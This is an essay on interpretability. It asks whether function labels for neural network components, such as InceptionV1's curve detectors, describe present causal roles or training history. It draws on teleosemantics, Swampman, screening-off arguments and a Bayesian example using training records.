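# Historical function assignments in neural network interpretability

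## What a function label says about part of a network

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, the systems behind image classifiers and chatbots. A network's designers specify how it learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Researchers therefore have to work out afterwards what the network's parts do. When they think they know what a part does, they give it a name, such as "curve detector", "induction head" or "deception feature". Such a name, called a function label, states what a component detects, does or is for. A component can be any part of a network that researchers can single out and intervene on, from one neuron to a pattern of activity across thousands.

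Assigning a historical function to a component means claiming that training produced or kept it because of a particular effect it had, which goes further than describing its present behaviour. Biologists reason this way about organs. Whether interpretability researchers can or need to do the same depends on what they mean by their labels and what evidence they have for them.

Some background on training is necessary first. A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it from the previous layer by a set of weights and adds up the results. In many image networks it passes on the total only if the total is positive, and researchers then say that the neuron fires. Training sets the weights, which start out random. The network processes a batch of examples, a formula turns its errors into a single number, the loss, and gradient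 descent works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. It then moves each weight a small step towards lower loss:

w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Engineers repeat the procedure many times, and some save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. A network's training history consists of its data, its objective and the whole sequence of weight changes, but checkpoints are usually the only part of that sequence that is kept.

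### The curve detector

"Curve detector" is one of the most closely scrutinized labels. It comes from Circuits, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers began in 2020, hoping to read algorithms off the weights of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in one of the network's early layers that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

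A researcher who calls one of these neurons a curve detector could be making any of these claims:

- A response claim: the neuron fires when there is a curve of the right orientation in its part of the image, and seldom otherwise.
- A use claim: later layers take its firing as a sign of a curve.
- A historical claim: training shaped the neuron as it did because the neuron's firing signalled curves.

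The claim that a neuron responds to a particular feature is harder to establish than it looks. For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying a family of curve-detecting neurons, focusing largely on one, 3b:379. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly are of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To rule that out, the team traced which neurons in the previous layer had activated it in each photograph, and found that curves were responsible. They also drew artificial curves, some of which raised the neuron's activity 24 standard deviations above its average. Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how the neuron had responded to them. When the neuron had fired strongly, the image reliably contained a curve.

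But the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and mostly weakly. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each level of activity by how much it adds to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They think labelling errors and noisy images can account for the rest. That is plausible, since tracing revealed faint curves that the hand labels had missed, but how to interpret a fair amount of the neuron's activity remains a matter of judgement.

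The evidence that later layers use the curve detectors is in the weights. Neurons in those layers that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors, and the weights are arranged as one would expect if the neurons detected these shapes by combining curves.

Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. They generated images that make the neurons fire as strongly as possible, looked at photographs that excite them, drew synthetic curves, and rotated images to see one neuron's response fade as the next one's grew. They also used the weights to work out how earlier neurons build the detectors and how later neurons use them, and they rebuilt the circuit by hand. All seven arguments concern the finished network, and nobody in the project examined the historical claim as closely. Cammarata and colleagues stress that nobody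 optimised the neurons to detect curves. The training objective was to classify photographs, and "somehow curve detectors fell out of gradient descent".

### How researchers make labels

Most labels begin with top-activating examples, the inputs on which a component is most active. A researcher collects these and looks for what they have in common. This method works badly when a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so no single name fits it.

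Researchers therefore often label features instead of neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity in one or many neurons that they treat as a meaningful unit. To find features, they commonly train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a large set of features and represents the first network's activity at any moment as a combination of just a few of them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to re-examine the early layers of the same image network, because polysemantic neurons had been an obstacle for the original project.

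The word "feature" causes some confusion. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that researchers use it both for something inside the model, such as a direction in its activity, and for a property of the input, such as a curve. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and what it represents the content. Labeling a vehicle a "curve feature" attributes content to it without stating that the content was inferred.

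Large language models have too many features for people to inspect one at a time. A second language model can read the examples that most strongly activate a feature and write a description of it. Researchers then score the description by whether it predicts when the feature activates on held-out text.

Researchers can also test a label by intervening on the network. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a component and see what changes in the output. In steering, they add activity along a feature's direction and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the label. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives a simple example of editing a model's internal activity. After "I ate these", a language model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers change what they take to be the model's representation of "these" from plural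 to singular, and "apple" becomes the likelier word, they have reason to think the model uses that representation.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that function labels regularly go beyond the evidence for them. A sparse autoencoder gives a compact description of a model's activity, but that description isn't guaranteed to be unique. A good automated description of a feature shows only what correlates with its activity, and they cite work in which such descriptions scored well even on random structure. An ablation shows that removing a circuit changes behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the circuit is the only mechanism for that behaviour or that the result will hold on other prompts. Joshi and colleagues sort claims, from least to most demanding, into associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular input, all of which concern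 a model that has finished training.

Function labels mostly don't describe a component's training history, though they can sound as if they do. "Detector" suggests a device that exists in order to detect something. When researchers explain why a network has a component, they tend to argue from plausibility. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article from the Circuits series, calls it "easy to guess" why curve detection would be useful to the rest of the network. The guess is probably right, but it is about usefulness, and nobody consulted a training record to make it.

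The recurrence of the same components across networks is the closest thing to historical evidence in the early work. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and also in models trained on Places365, a different image dataset. If the same component keeps forming in networks with different designs and training data, training on photographs must somehow favour it. Olah and colleagues describe their evidence as anecdotal, and it does not show which of the component's effects training favoured.

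### Two notions of function

Philosophers of biology have argued for decades about what makes something a function, and their usual example is the heart. A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Doctors find the sound useful, but nearly everyone would call pumping the heart's function and the thump an accident.

One explanation of the difference is historical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* credits Larry Wright with the first developed philosophical defence of it, in the 1970s. On Wright's analysis, the function of X is Z if and only if two conditions hold:

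1. Z is a consequence of X's being there.
2. X is there because it does Z.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump, not because they thump. The analysis has trouble with malfunctioning hearts, since a heart that can't pump fails the first condition. It also counts too many effects as functions. Suppose a man grips a live electric pole and the current prevents him from letting go. His grip is there because it lets the current through, so the analysis counts letting the current through as the grip's function.

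Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided these results by tying functions explicitly to selection. Under Neander's 1991 definition, written for physiology, an organ's proper function is whatever organs of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind it. A stopped heart belongs to a type with that history, so it still has the function of pumping, even though it is failing to perform it. In a neural network, where training is the selection process, a component's selected-effect function is the effect that explains why training produced or kept it.

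Teleosemantics, a family of theories about mental representation, builds on this idea by holding that what a state represents depends on its function, usually its selected-effect function. Certain fibres in a frog's optic nerve become active when something small moves nearby, and prompt the frog to snap its tongue. Garson and Papineau explain in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* that evolution favoured this connection because it gets the frog fed, so on the standard view the activity represents an insect, which must be there for the snap to succeed. Neander instead holds that the activity represents whatever the fibres have the function of responding to, which may be only something that looks like an insect. Much of the appeal of both versions is that they allow the frog to be wrong. A similar choice would arise for a curve detector, which might represent the curve in the image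 or whatever the later layers need to be there.

The other main account of functions, causal-role function, does not depend on history. *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) takes its definition from Robert Cummins, who proposed in 1975 that ascribing a function to something means saying it has a capacity that helps explain some capacity of the system containing it. The heart's pumping, unlike its thump, helps explain how the body circulates blood. Carl Craver adds that a part of this kind gets its apparent purpose from its place in the larger system, so its function does not need an evolutionary basis.

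Selected-effect functions distinguish what an organ is for from what it happens to do, without reference to anyone's interests. Causal roles depend on which system and which capacity the investigator has chosen, so the heart's thump has a causal role for someone explaining how doctors diagnose heart disease. Malfunction is more contested. Garson and Papineau think that rivals of the selected-effect theory struggle to explain how a part can have a function it is unable to perform. Mace, however, counts a part as dysfunctional when it fails to perform its role in the containing system. That seems workable as long as we can independently determine what role a broken part should have had, for instance from intact parts of the same kind.

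One advantage of causal roles is that researchers can test them on the system they are studying. Critics of the historical account go further and argue that a component's past doesn't help explain what it does now. But even causal roles are difficult to test in neuroscience. Mace discusses the dentate gyrus, a region of the hippocampus, where researchers activated certain cells in mice and the animals froze as though they remembered an electric shock. At least six proposed functions of the region fit that result, including storing the memory and indexing a memory stored elsewhere. This is partly because experimenters can't hold the rest of the brain constant while they manipulate one part of it. They can do so with an artificial network, where they can also read and alter every weight and run the same input as often as they like. Even then, an ablation that damages a model's performance may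 fit several explanations of what the missing component was doing.

An example from the Circuits project shows how causal role and historical function can differ. *Curve Circuits* (2021) presents a set of artificial neurons whose weights the researchers chose by hand, using what they had learned from InceptionV1. These neurons respond much as the natural ones do across a range of radii and orientations. If they replaced the originals, they could presumably do the same job for the later layers, and their causal role would be the same. But no training process strengthened them for signalling curves. If they have a historical function at all, it comes from their makers' intentions, as a corkscrew's does. A researcher who would call both sets curve detectors is using the label for a causal role.

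### Whether gradient descent is a form of selection

A component can have a selected-effect function only if something selected it, and it isn't obvious that training selects anything. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary, leave different numbers of offspring and pass on what made them succeed. Gradient descent adjusts a single network. It calculates a direction and moves all the weights at once, rather than trying random variants to see which do best. Neander's definition refers to ancestors and genes, so it doesn't apply to gradient descent.

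Justin Garson has proposed a more general theory that doesn't require reproduction, only that some members of a population persist when others don't, because of something they do. Garson and Papineau illustrate it with an imaginary rat. Two neurons in its brain connect to a third, which triggers feeding. The first responds to red things, which are edible, and the second to blue things, which aren't. The rat gets a reward when it bites something red but not when it bites something blue, so the connection from the "red" neuron survives and the other disappears. Neither connection has reproduced, but the survivor is there because it caused feeding, and Garson and Papineau conclude that causing feeding is its function.

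Justine Kingsbury objects that this account assigns functions to far too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks hardness is the function of a rock. Garson and Papineau reply that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances, and the erosion of one rock makes no difference to the next. They add that the kind of selection that produces complex organs is cumulative, with each round building on the results of the last, whereas erosion sorts the rocks only once.

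Gradient descent meets these standards fairly well. Its steps are cumulative, since each starts from the weights the previous step produced. Components also affect one another's chances of developing, because once one has removed an error, the loss exerts little further pressure to build another that removes the same error. The size and direction of every step depend on how changes in the weights affect the loss, as measured by ∂L/∂w. Garson and Papineau emphasize this dependence on effects. They don't count simple associative learning as selection, because neurons that fire together become connected whatever the consequences, with no feedback from an effect strengthening the connection.

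The fit is also worse because both of the rat's connections exist before the reward comes, and one of them lasts, whereas the random weights at the start of training contain no curve detector. Gradient descent builds it gradually. But Garson and Papineau extend their account to groups of synapses that experience strengthens relative to other groups, and "strengthened" describes what happens in a network better than "retained".

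Goldstein and Levinstein accept training as a form of artificial selection. They say the crucial difference from natural selection is that training moves weights towards lower loss, whereas mutations are random. But they don't think this matters for teleosemantics, because in both cases an optimisation process creates a clear sense of a goal, and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. On their account, the function of a configuration of weights is its role in minimising the loss.

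Lowering the loss may be enough to give the whole network a goal, but it is too coarse a function for labelling components. Every useful component helps to lower the loss, just as every useful organ helps an animal to survive and reproduce, and biologists still want to know how each organ helps, as the heart does by pumping blood. To call a neuron a curve detector in the historical sense, a researcher would have to show that gradient descent strengthened it because it signalled curves, rather than clocks, edges or something with no name. Whether this happened is a question of fact that researchers with checkpoints can investigate, even if they never agree on whether to call the process "selection", which is partly a choice about words.

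### Task, reinforced effect and date

People who describe what a component "was trained to do" tend to conflate three facts about its past: the task the designers set, the effect for which gradient descent reinforced the component, and when the component formed. InceptionV1's task was classifying photographs, and most language models are first trained to predict the next piece of text. The task is usually public, and saved checkpoints can show when a component formed. Only the reinforced effect is a selected-effect function, and it is by far the hardest of the three to establish because it requires evidence of how the component affected the loss while it was forming.

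The task a network was trained on is an unreliable guide to which effects training reinforced in its parts. Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots", arguing that because designers train them only to predict words, nothing inside them represents the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that keeping track of the world may help a model predict words, in which case training it to predict words would also reinforce keeping track of the world. Their reply shows only that this is possible, and a claim that a particular component tracks the world would still need evidence about that component. But training does sometimes reinforce effects that designers didn't ask for, as when InceptionV1 developed curve detectors while being trained to classify photographs.

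The time at which a component appears in training can also mislead us about its function. A component that appears just as a model acquires an ability may produce that ability, but it may instead depend on the same earlier development, or have formed at the same time for another reason. Its function can also change later. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Early in training, the network had memorised its examples, so it answered perfectly on sums it had seen and badly on new ones. After thousands more passes through the data, it had learned a general method that worked on new sums too, and further training then removed the memorising mechanism.

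If that machinery had stayed in place without doing anything, it would have been vestigial. A vestigial component did useful work earlier in training and no longer does. The term comes from biology, where it describes organs like the emu's wings, which descend from forelimbs that evolution once favoured for flight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith adjust the selected-effect theory to such cases by counting only recent selection, so the emu's wings no longer have the function of flight. The same adjustment would suit networks. If a component stops affecting the loss, the gradient on its weights falls to zero, and the component can remain indefinitely unless the training recipe also penalises large weights. To show that a component is vestigial, researchers would need an early checkpoint at which ablating it hurts performance and a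 late one at which ablating it makes no difference.

A by-product is an effect or component that came along with something training reinforced but didn't contribute to the reinforcement, just as the heart's thumping sound came along with its pumping. Curve detectors may have an example. Besides curves, they respond slightly to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, which Cammarata and colleagues call "combing". Combing may be useful, because many curves in photographs have such lines, as on spoked wheels and the rims of clocks, and it might also help the network detect fur. Or it may be a side effect of a shortcut in how the circuit is built. Cammarata and colleagues list several explanations but don't clearly favour any of them.

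Combing also appears in many models, including some trained on Places365. Recurrence therefore can't distinguish a function from a by-product, because curve detection and combing both recur. Ablating combing in the finished network would show whether it helps now. Finding out whether it ever helped would require removing it during training to see whether the loss rises, or training a network on images without spokes, clock marks or fur to see whether combing still forms.

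## The objection that past selection cannot explain present behaviour

Critics of historical functions think that a component's history cannot help explain what it does now. Suppose a team retrained InceptionV1 on photographs without spokes, clock marks or fur, and combing no longer formed. The team would have learned something about where combing comes from, but it would be no better at predicting how the original network's curve detectors will respond to a new photograph, because it could already calculate that from the network's weights.

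### Training acts only through the weights

For neural networks, the argument is short:

1. A network's output depends on its weights and its input. The fixed layout of layers and connections counts here as part of the weights, and anything else the network reads while it runs, such as an earlier conversation, counts as part of the input.
2. Training affects the output only by changing the weights.
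3. So if we know the weights and the input, learning the training history changes no prediction about the output.

In symbols:

P(output | weights, input, history) = P(output | weights, input)

The statement uses probabilities because a language model usually computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software then picks a word at random. The weights and the input determine those probabilities.

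Philosophers say that the weights and the input screen off the history, meaning that once we know the weights and the input, the history no longer changes what we should predict about the network's behaviour. The same holds for the activity of any component inside the network, and for experiments. If a researcher ablates a curve detector, the weights, the input and the ablation together determine what the network does next. A different history would not change the result of any test on a finished network with the same weights.

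Training is still relevant to behaviour. Someone who hasn't seen the weights would predict very different outputs from a network trained on X-rays and one trained on photographs of dogs. Training also causes the output, since different training would usually have produced different weights and so different outputs. This distinguishes it from the falling barometer that Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, use as an example of a mere correlate, because a storm would arrive even if someone smashed every barometer. *Having been selected for* something, however, is like the barometer reading. If we could change whether training had reinforced a neuron for signalling curves without changing any weights, the output would stay the same.

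In the philosophy of mind, this is the charge that teleosemantics makes content epiphenomenal, meaning that what a state represents has no effects and explains nothing. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, traces the charge to Eric Saidel, Thomas Polger, Mark Bickhard and Mark Bauer. In *Teleosemantics and the Epiphenomenality of Content* (2001), Saidel explains that philosophers who want to fit the mind into the natural world have to show how mental content could be part of nature, and that they usually also want content to help cause behaviour. A historical theory may make content part of nature but leave it unable to cause anything. If a frog's brain state represents a fly because of what such states did for the frog's ancestors, the neurons firing now seem to make the frog snap without any help from what the state represents.

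The objection counts against historical function labels only when the question is what the network will do. The finished weights determine what a neuron responds to and how later layers use it, so once we know the weights well enough, the training history adds nothing. A claim about what training reinforced can still be true and meaningful, because it is about the history itself. The weights don't settle such a claim, since different histories could in principle produce the same weights.

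### Two networks with identical weights

Two image classifiers could have identical weights but different histories. Engineers might train one on photographs, while someone types in the other's weights by hand and, without copying, happens to enter the same numbers. The two networks would give the same answer to every photograph, and ablating the same neuron would do the same damage to each. But gradient descent strengthened a neuron for signalling curves only in the trained network, so if "curve detector" is a historical label, it applies to that neuron and not to its exact duplicate.

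Donald Davidson introduced the original, biological version of this case, Swampman, in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by chance a creature forms that matches Davidson atom for atom. It walks and talks as he does, but it has no ancestors and has never learned anything. Standard teleosemantics implies that Swampman has no beliefs about the water it is standing in. Hundertmark calls this by far the scariest threat to the theory. In an informal survey described in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, naturalistically minded philosophers gave it as their most important reason for not adopting teleosemantics.

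The network version of the thought experiment is easier to judge than Davidson's, because nobody has to decide whether the hand-typed network has thoughts. A researcher who wants to know what the duplicated neuron does can study it in either network and get the same answer.

Tracr, a compiler published by David Lindner and colleagues in 2023, produces something fairly close to the hand-typed network. It turns short, human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their programs include one that sorts a sequence and one that checks whether brackets match. The resulting network is never trained, but it has working parts that researchers can find, label and ablate. Because the program specifies what those parts should do, researchers can use compiled networks to check whether an interpretability method finds the right answer.

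Compiled networks differ from Swampman in that people designed them for a purpose, and the program they were compiled from is part of their origin. They are also small and tidy compared with trained networks. But they show that a label can be correct about how a transformer works even when the transformer has no training history.

*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an essay posted to an online forum, distinguishes historical from structural optimisation. A thing is historically optimised if some process actually shaped it towards an end, and structurally optimised if it has the structure we'd expect of something shaped that way. Swampman is only structurally optimised. A purely structural test of meaning is too permissive, though. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas will briefly form the symbols "1+1=2", and the test would count them as meaningful. The essay leaves open which kind of optimisation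 meaning requires, and suggests that even on the historical view Swampman might soon acquire meaningful thoughts, as his brain adjusts them to what he sees. A hand-typed network would likewise begin to acquire a history if someone trained it further, but not if its weights stayed frozen, as they usually do in an interpretability experiment.

David Papineau defended the historical theory again in 2022, but conceded that selection history may add little to our understanding of how representation operates today. He thinks it matters because it explains why representing systems form a natural kind at all. Such systems share a cluster of features, even in very different animals. One part produces a signal and another part acts on it. The signals vary to match different conditions, such as prey in different directions. The system can recognise the same thing from varied evidence, as a monkey recognises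 a leopard from different angles. It also builds intermediate representations, such as those of edges, and learning fine-tunes the whole arrangement.

These animals didn't inherit the cluster from one ancestor, since eyes alone evolved separately dozens of times. Papineau explains the cluster by similar selection pressures, which also explain why swallows, bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses and can swoop after insects. He therefore identifies representation with having been selected to fit behaviour to circumstances, much as chemists identify water with H2O. On this view, Swampman resembles a creature that represents but doesn't represent anything himself, just as another clear, tasteless liquid might resemble water without being water.

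Peter Schulte objected that the comparison with water fails because being made of H2O explains how a sample of water behaves, whereas a history of selection doesn't explain how an animal's brain behaves now. Papineau answered that whatever makes something a kind has to explain why its features occur together across many instances, but needn't explain how they arise in each one.

Papineau may be right about kinds, but his reasoning doesn't answer the screening-off argument. Applied to networks, it could explain why curve detectors keep forming in networks with different designs, as Olah and colleagues observed, but it wouldn't help anyone predict how neuron 3b:379 responds to a bicycle. It also depends on Swampman being imaginary. Papineau grants that if the world contained many swamp creatures, scientists could not have found that selection is what all representing systems have in common.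 It seems safe to assume there are no such creatures among animals, but the equivalent assumption about networks is much less safe, because engineers can write weights without training.

### Functions without a history

One response is to define functions without reference to history, as some teleosemanticists have done. Timothy Schroeder bases functions on regulation, so a toad's brain state represents prey if some system in the toad regulates that state to match the presence of prey. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the trait did it. Under either definition, Swampman can have functions and mental content.

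Hundertmark argues that theories like Schroeder's and Nanay's either rely on history after all or make content far too easy to lose. Both theories depend on what a system *would* do under certain conditions, and someone has to specify those conditions. If they are the animal's actual conditions, then on Schroeder's theory a blindfolded animal's visual states lose their content, because nothing in the animal can correct them to match its surroundings. But animals in the dark can still have visual imagery or hallucinations. On Nanay's theory, an animal so badly injured that it can no longer do anything for its fitness would have none of the representations that Nanay thinks guide action, yet it clearly still acts.

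Suppose instead that the conditions are normal ones. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve in water under normal conditions, which don't include cling film. In the same way, a blindfolded animal's visual system would still be able to track its surroundings if the blindfold came off. Hundertmark thinks that the normal conditions for a visual system are plausibly those in which everything works as designed, and that for organisms "design" refers to selection. If so, these theories depend on the history they were meant to avoid, and they again face the Swampman problem and the charge of epiphenomenality.

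Causal-role labels in interpretability have a mild form of this problem. If a researcher ablates every later neuron that reads a curve detector, the detector stops contributing to classification. If the network receives pure static, the detector's activity carries no useful information about curves. Researchers don't withdraw the label in either case, because they mean it to apply to an intact network processing ordinary photographs.

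Interpretability researchers can state the conditions under which a function label applies. For example, they can say that a neuron contributes to classifying photographs like those in their test set when the rest of the network is left unchanged. They don't have to claim that these conditions are normal in any deeper sense. A theory of mental content can't depend on conditions a researcher chooses, because it has to explain what an animal's state represents whether or not anyone is studying the animal. But the interpretability researcher's label holds only for the stated conditions, so applying it to X-rays is a new claim that needs new evidence.

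Hundertmark thinks his opponents' best way out is to let a part's function depend on what parts of its type do, rather than on what it can do itself. But someone still has to decide which parts belong to the type, and he doubts that such theories would avoid the Swampman problem or the charge that they make functions epiphenomenal.

### Triggering and structuring causes

Fred Dretske accepted that present mechanisms produce behaviour and tried to find a different explanatory role for history. He distinguished triggering causes, which start a process, from structuring causes, which are responsible for one thing leading to another. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature triggers the process, but the thermostat turns on the heater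 rather than the washing machine because someone connected it to the heater.

In a trained network, the photograph is the trigger and training is the structuring cause. The photograph explains why a curve detector fires at a given moment, while training explains why this neuron responds to curves, when with other weights it might have responded to clocks or to nothing recognisable. On Ludwig's description, a structuring cause produces its effect by producing a condition the effect needs, which in a network is the weights. This is compatible with screening off, because anyone who has the weights can predict the firing just as well without considering the training. Dretske answers the objection by changing what is explained, from the firing to the connection between curves and firing.

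A structuring cause may not have to lie in the past. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske (2004) gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and hardware and programming conditions are the structuring causes. Those conditions are still present while the cursor moves. Their counterpart in a network would be the weights, and someone asking why a photograph made the neuron fire could stop there. They would need the training history only to explain why the weights are as they are.

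Dretske hoped to show that what a state represents helps to explain behaviour. On his theory, a state represents something once learning has recruited it to cause some movement *because* it indicated that thing. For example, if a state reliably occurs when food is present, and learning therefore connects it to approaching the food, the state comes to represent food.

Ludwig thinks that this brings in the content too late. By the time the state has the function of indicating food, it already causes the approach, so that function can't have established the connection. The connection was established because the state indicated food earlier. The same order of events holds for a curve detector. While it was forming, its activity correlated with curves, and (if the historical claim is true) this lowered the loss, so gradient descent strengthened it. The detector acquires the function of signalling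 curves as a result of those events, so the function can't have been one of their causes.

A defender could say that the function label is still useful because it points to the facts that explain the behaviour. Ludwig answers that we could then cite those facts directly. This seems right to me for networks, or at least hard to resist. A researcher who has measured how a neuron affected the loss at successive checkpoints gains little by adding that its function is to signal curves, and without that measurement they have no grounds for adding it.

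Ludwig also doubts that we care about history when we explain what people do. If you became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain their behaviour by what they believed and wanted. Beliefs also don't have fixed effects that learning could have built in. If you believe that someone has insulted you, you may hit them, plot against them or do nothing, depending on what else you believe and want. Similarly, a feature's effect on a language model's next word depends on which other features are active. Even a complete account of why training strengthened the feature would leave open what it does in a combination that never occurred in training. Researchers can find out by intervening on the feature in a prompt that produces that combination.

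Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, discusses a related worry, which comes from Peter Godfrey-Smith and Nicholas Shea. Standard teleosemantics defines what a state represents as the condition that explains why acting on it succeeded in the past. To say that an animal succeeds because it represents the world correctly is then uncomfortably close to saying that it succeeds because the conditions for success hold. It is like explaining that a pill causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Shea's remedy is to require in addition that the state R carry information about the condition C, so that C is more likely when R occurs than when it doesn't:

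P(C | R) > P(C | not R)

Artiga argues that the standard theory can answer the worry without this addition, and that the addition wouldn't answer it. Whoever is right about animals, a neuron's function label is empty in this way if it is only "lowers the loss".

### Why a part is there and how it works

Perhaps the objection is aimed at a claim that nobody needs to make, that historical functions explain how a mechanism works. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates the question of how children develop the capacity to recall past events from the question of how people encode such memories. Answering the first requires earlier causes rather than a description of working parts. Siegel and Craver make the same division for the kidney. Evolution and embryonic development explain how we came to have an organ that regulates the concentration of the blood, and the arrangement of its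 filters and tubes explains how it does so. Historical functions explain how something came about, so it's no defect if they don't describe the mechanism.

Philosophers disagree about how much selection explains even in biology. Elliott Sober argued in the 1980s that natural selection explains the make-up of a population but not the traits of the individuals in it. He compared it to a school that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admissions policy explains why a classroom is full of good readers, but not why any particular child reads well. Karen Neander replied that selection is cumulative. She argued that by making some traits common, it changes which new variations are likely to arise, and so helps explain how complex traits come to exist in individuals. Sober defended his position in a 1995 reply.

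Gradient descent largely avoids this dispute because each step changes the network whose components we want to explain. Training can therefore explain why that network has a curve detector. Sober's point does apply when a company trains twenty networks and releases the best one. The company's choice explains why customers get a good network, but not why that network has curve detectors.

Keeping the two questions apart protects historical functions from the objection, but it also limits what researchers can use them to explain. *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* (Rama, 2024) examines the mistake of explaining how an individual organism develops or works by describing how its population evolved. Training happens to a single network, so explaining a network by its training history isn't exactly this fallacy. But people make a similar mistake when they explain how a model adds numbers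 by saying that training rewarded correct sums. In the modular-addition network, correct sums lowered the loss both before and after the switch from memorising to the general method, so knowing that they were rewarded doesn't show which method the network was using.

### History as evidence about the weights

The most practical defence of history starts from the fact that researchers can have all of a network's billions of weights and not know what most of them do. The screening-off equation describes someone who can work out everything that follows from the weights, and nobody can. This hardly matters for a single input, since researchers can run the network and see what it does. But a function label also covers inputs that nobody has tried, and the training record may help with those.

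Suppose a component fires on every picture of a stop sign in a test set, and researchers have narrowed its function down to detecting either octagons or the colour red. Every test image shows a red octagon, so the tests can't distinguish between the two, and the researchers consider both equally likely.

They then consult the training record. The training images included many red cars and red flowers, so a component that responded to red alone would have been little use for finding stop signs. From this and from similar runs, the researchers estimate that such training would leave an octagon detector in that position with probability 0.6 and a red detector with probability 0.1. In the remaining cases it would leave something else, which they have already ruled out. The odds are now 6 to 1 in favour of octagons:

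P(octagon detector | record) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86

History can inform us about present function. Without any new experiment on the network, the record has allowed researchers to go from guessing no better than chance to making a fairly confident guess.

Next they make 20 pictures of green octagons, and the component fires on all of them. An octagon detector would fire on each picture with probability 0.95, and a red detector with probability 0.05, so each picture multiplies the odds in favour of an octagon detector by 0.95/0.05, or 19.

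| Green octagons shown, all causing firing | Odds for octagons without the record | Odds for octagons with the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 1 | 19 to 1 | 114 to 1 |
| 2 | 361 to 1 | 2,166 to 1 |
| 20 | about 4 × 10²⁵ to 1 | about 2 × 10²⁶ to 1 |

The odds in the last row shouldn't be taken literally, because the calculation treats the 20 pictures as independent and assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true, when the component might detect any shape with many corners. But the comparison between the columns doesn't depend on such enormous numbers. The record multiplied the odds by 6, less than a single green octagon did. Even if it had wrongly favoured red by 6 to 1, two green octagons would have brought the odds to about 60 to 1 for octagons.

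Defenders of historical function assignments can fairly claim that the training record is evidence, and that it is most useful when researchers have done few tests or can't do the right ones. Researchers can also use the record to choose a test. If every octagon in the training data was red and every red object was an octagon, they need an image from outside that data to tell whether a component responds to the colour or the shape. Critics can reply that in these cases the record is only a clue to what the component does now, and that a direct test soon makes the clue unnecessary.

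The critics have a further advantage if red and octagonal always occurred together in training. Signalling either one would have lowered the loss equally well, so there may be no fact about which of the two gradient descent reinforced. The component's selected-effect function would then be indeterminate, but researchers could still find out which property it responds to by showing the network a green octagon. Colour and shape are easy to separate in a test like this, but it is much less obvious how to design one for a feature labelled "deception".

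## A horse feature that fires on a cow

Once a network's weights and input are known, its training history adds no information about what it will compute, but researchers might still need that history to say whether a feature has fired in error. johnswentworth and Petersen (2025) argue this in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue posted to the forum LessWrong on 29 April 2025. "John" (johnswentworth) speaks for alignment research, and "Steve" (Steve Petersen) explains what philosophers of mind have learned about the problem.

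In this example, a network that cleans up noisy images has a feature for horses. When the network is given a picture of a cow at night, the horse feature fires, and the network fills in the picture as though it showed a horse. Most people would say that the feature fired in error. But a researcher who labels features by what they correlate with sees only that this one fires on horses and on some cows at night, so the most accurate label is "horse or cow at night". Under that label, the feature fired correctly, because the picture shows a cow at night.

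The same thing happens with any other exception. If the label is simply the set of inputs on which the feature's activity f exceeds some threshold t,

L = {x : f(x) > t}

then every input that makes the feature fire belongs to L by definition, and the feature can't raise a false alarm.

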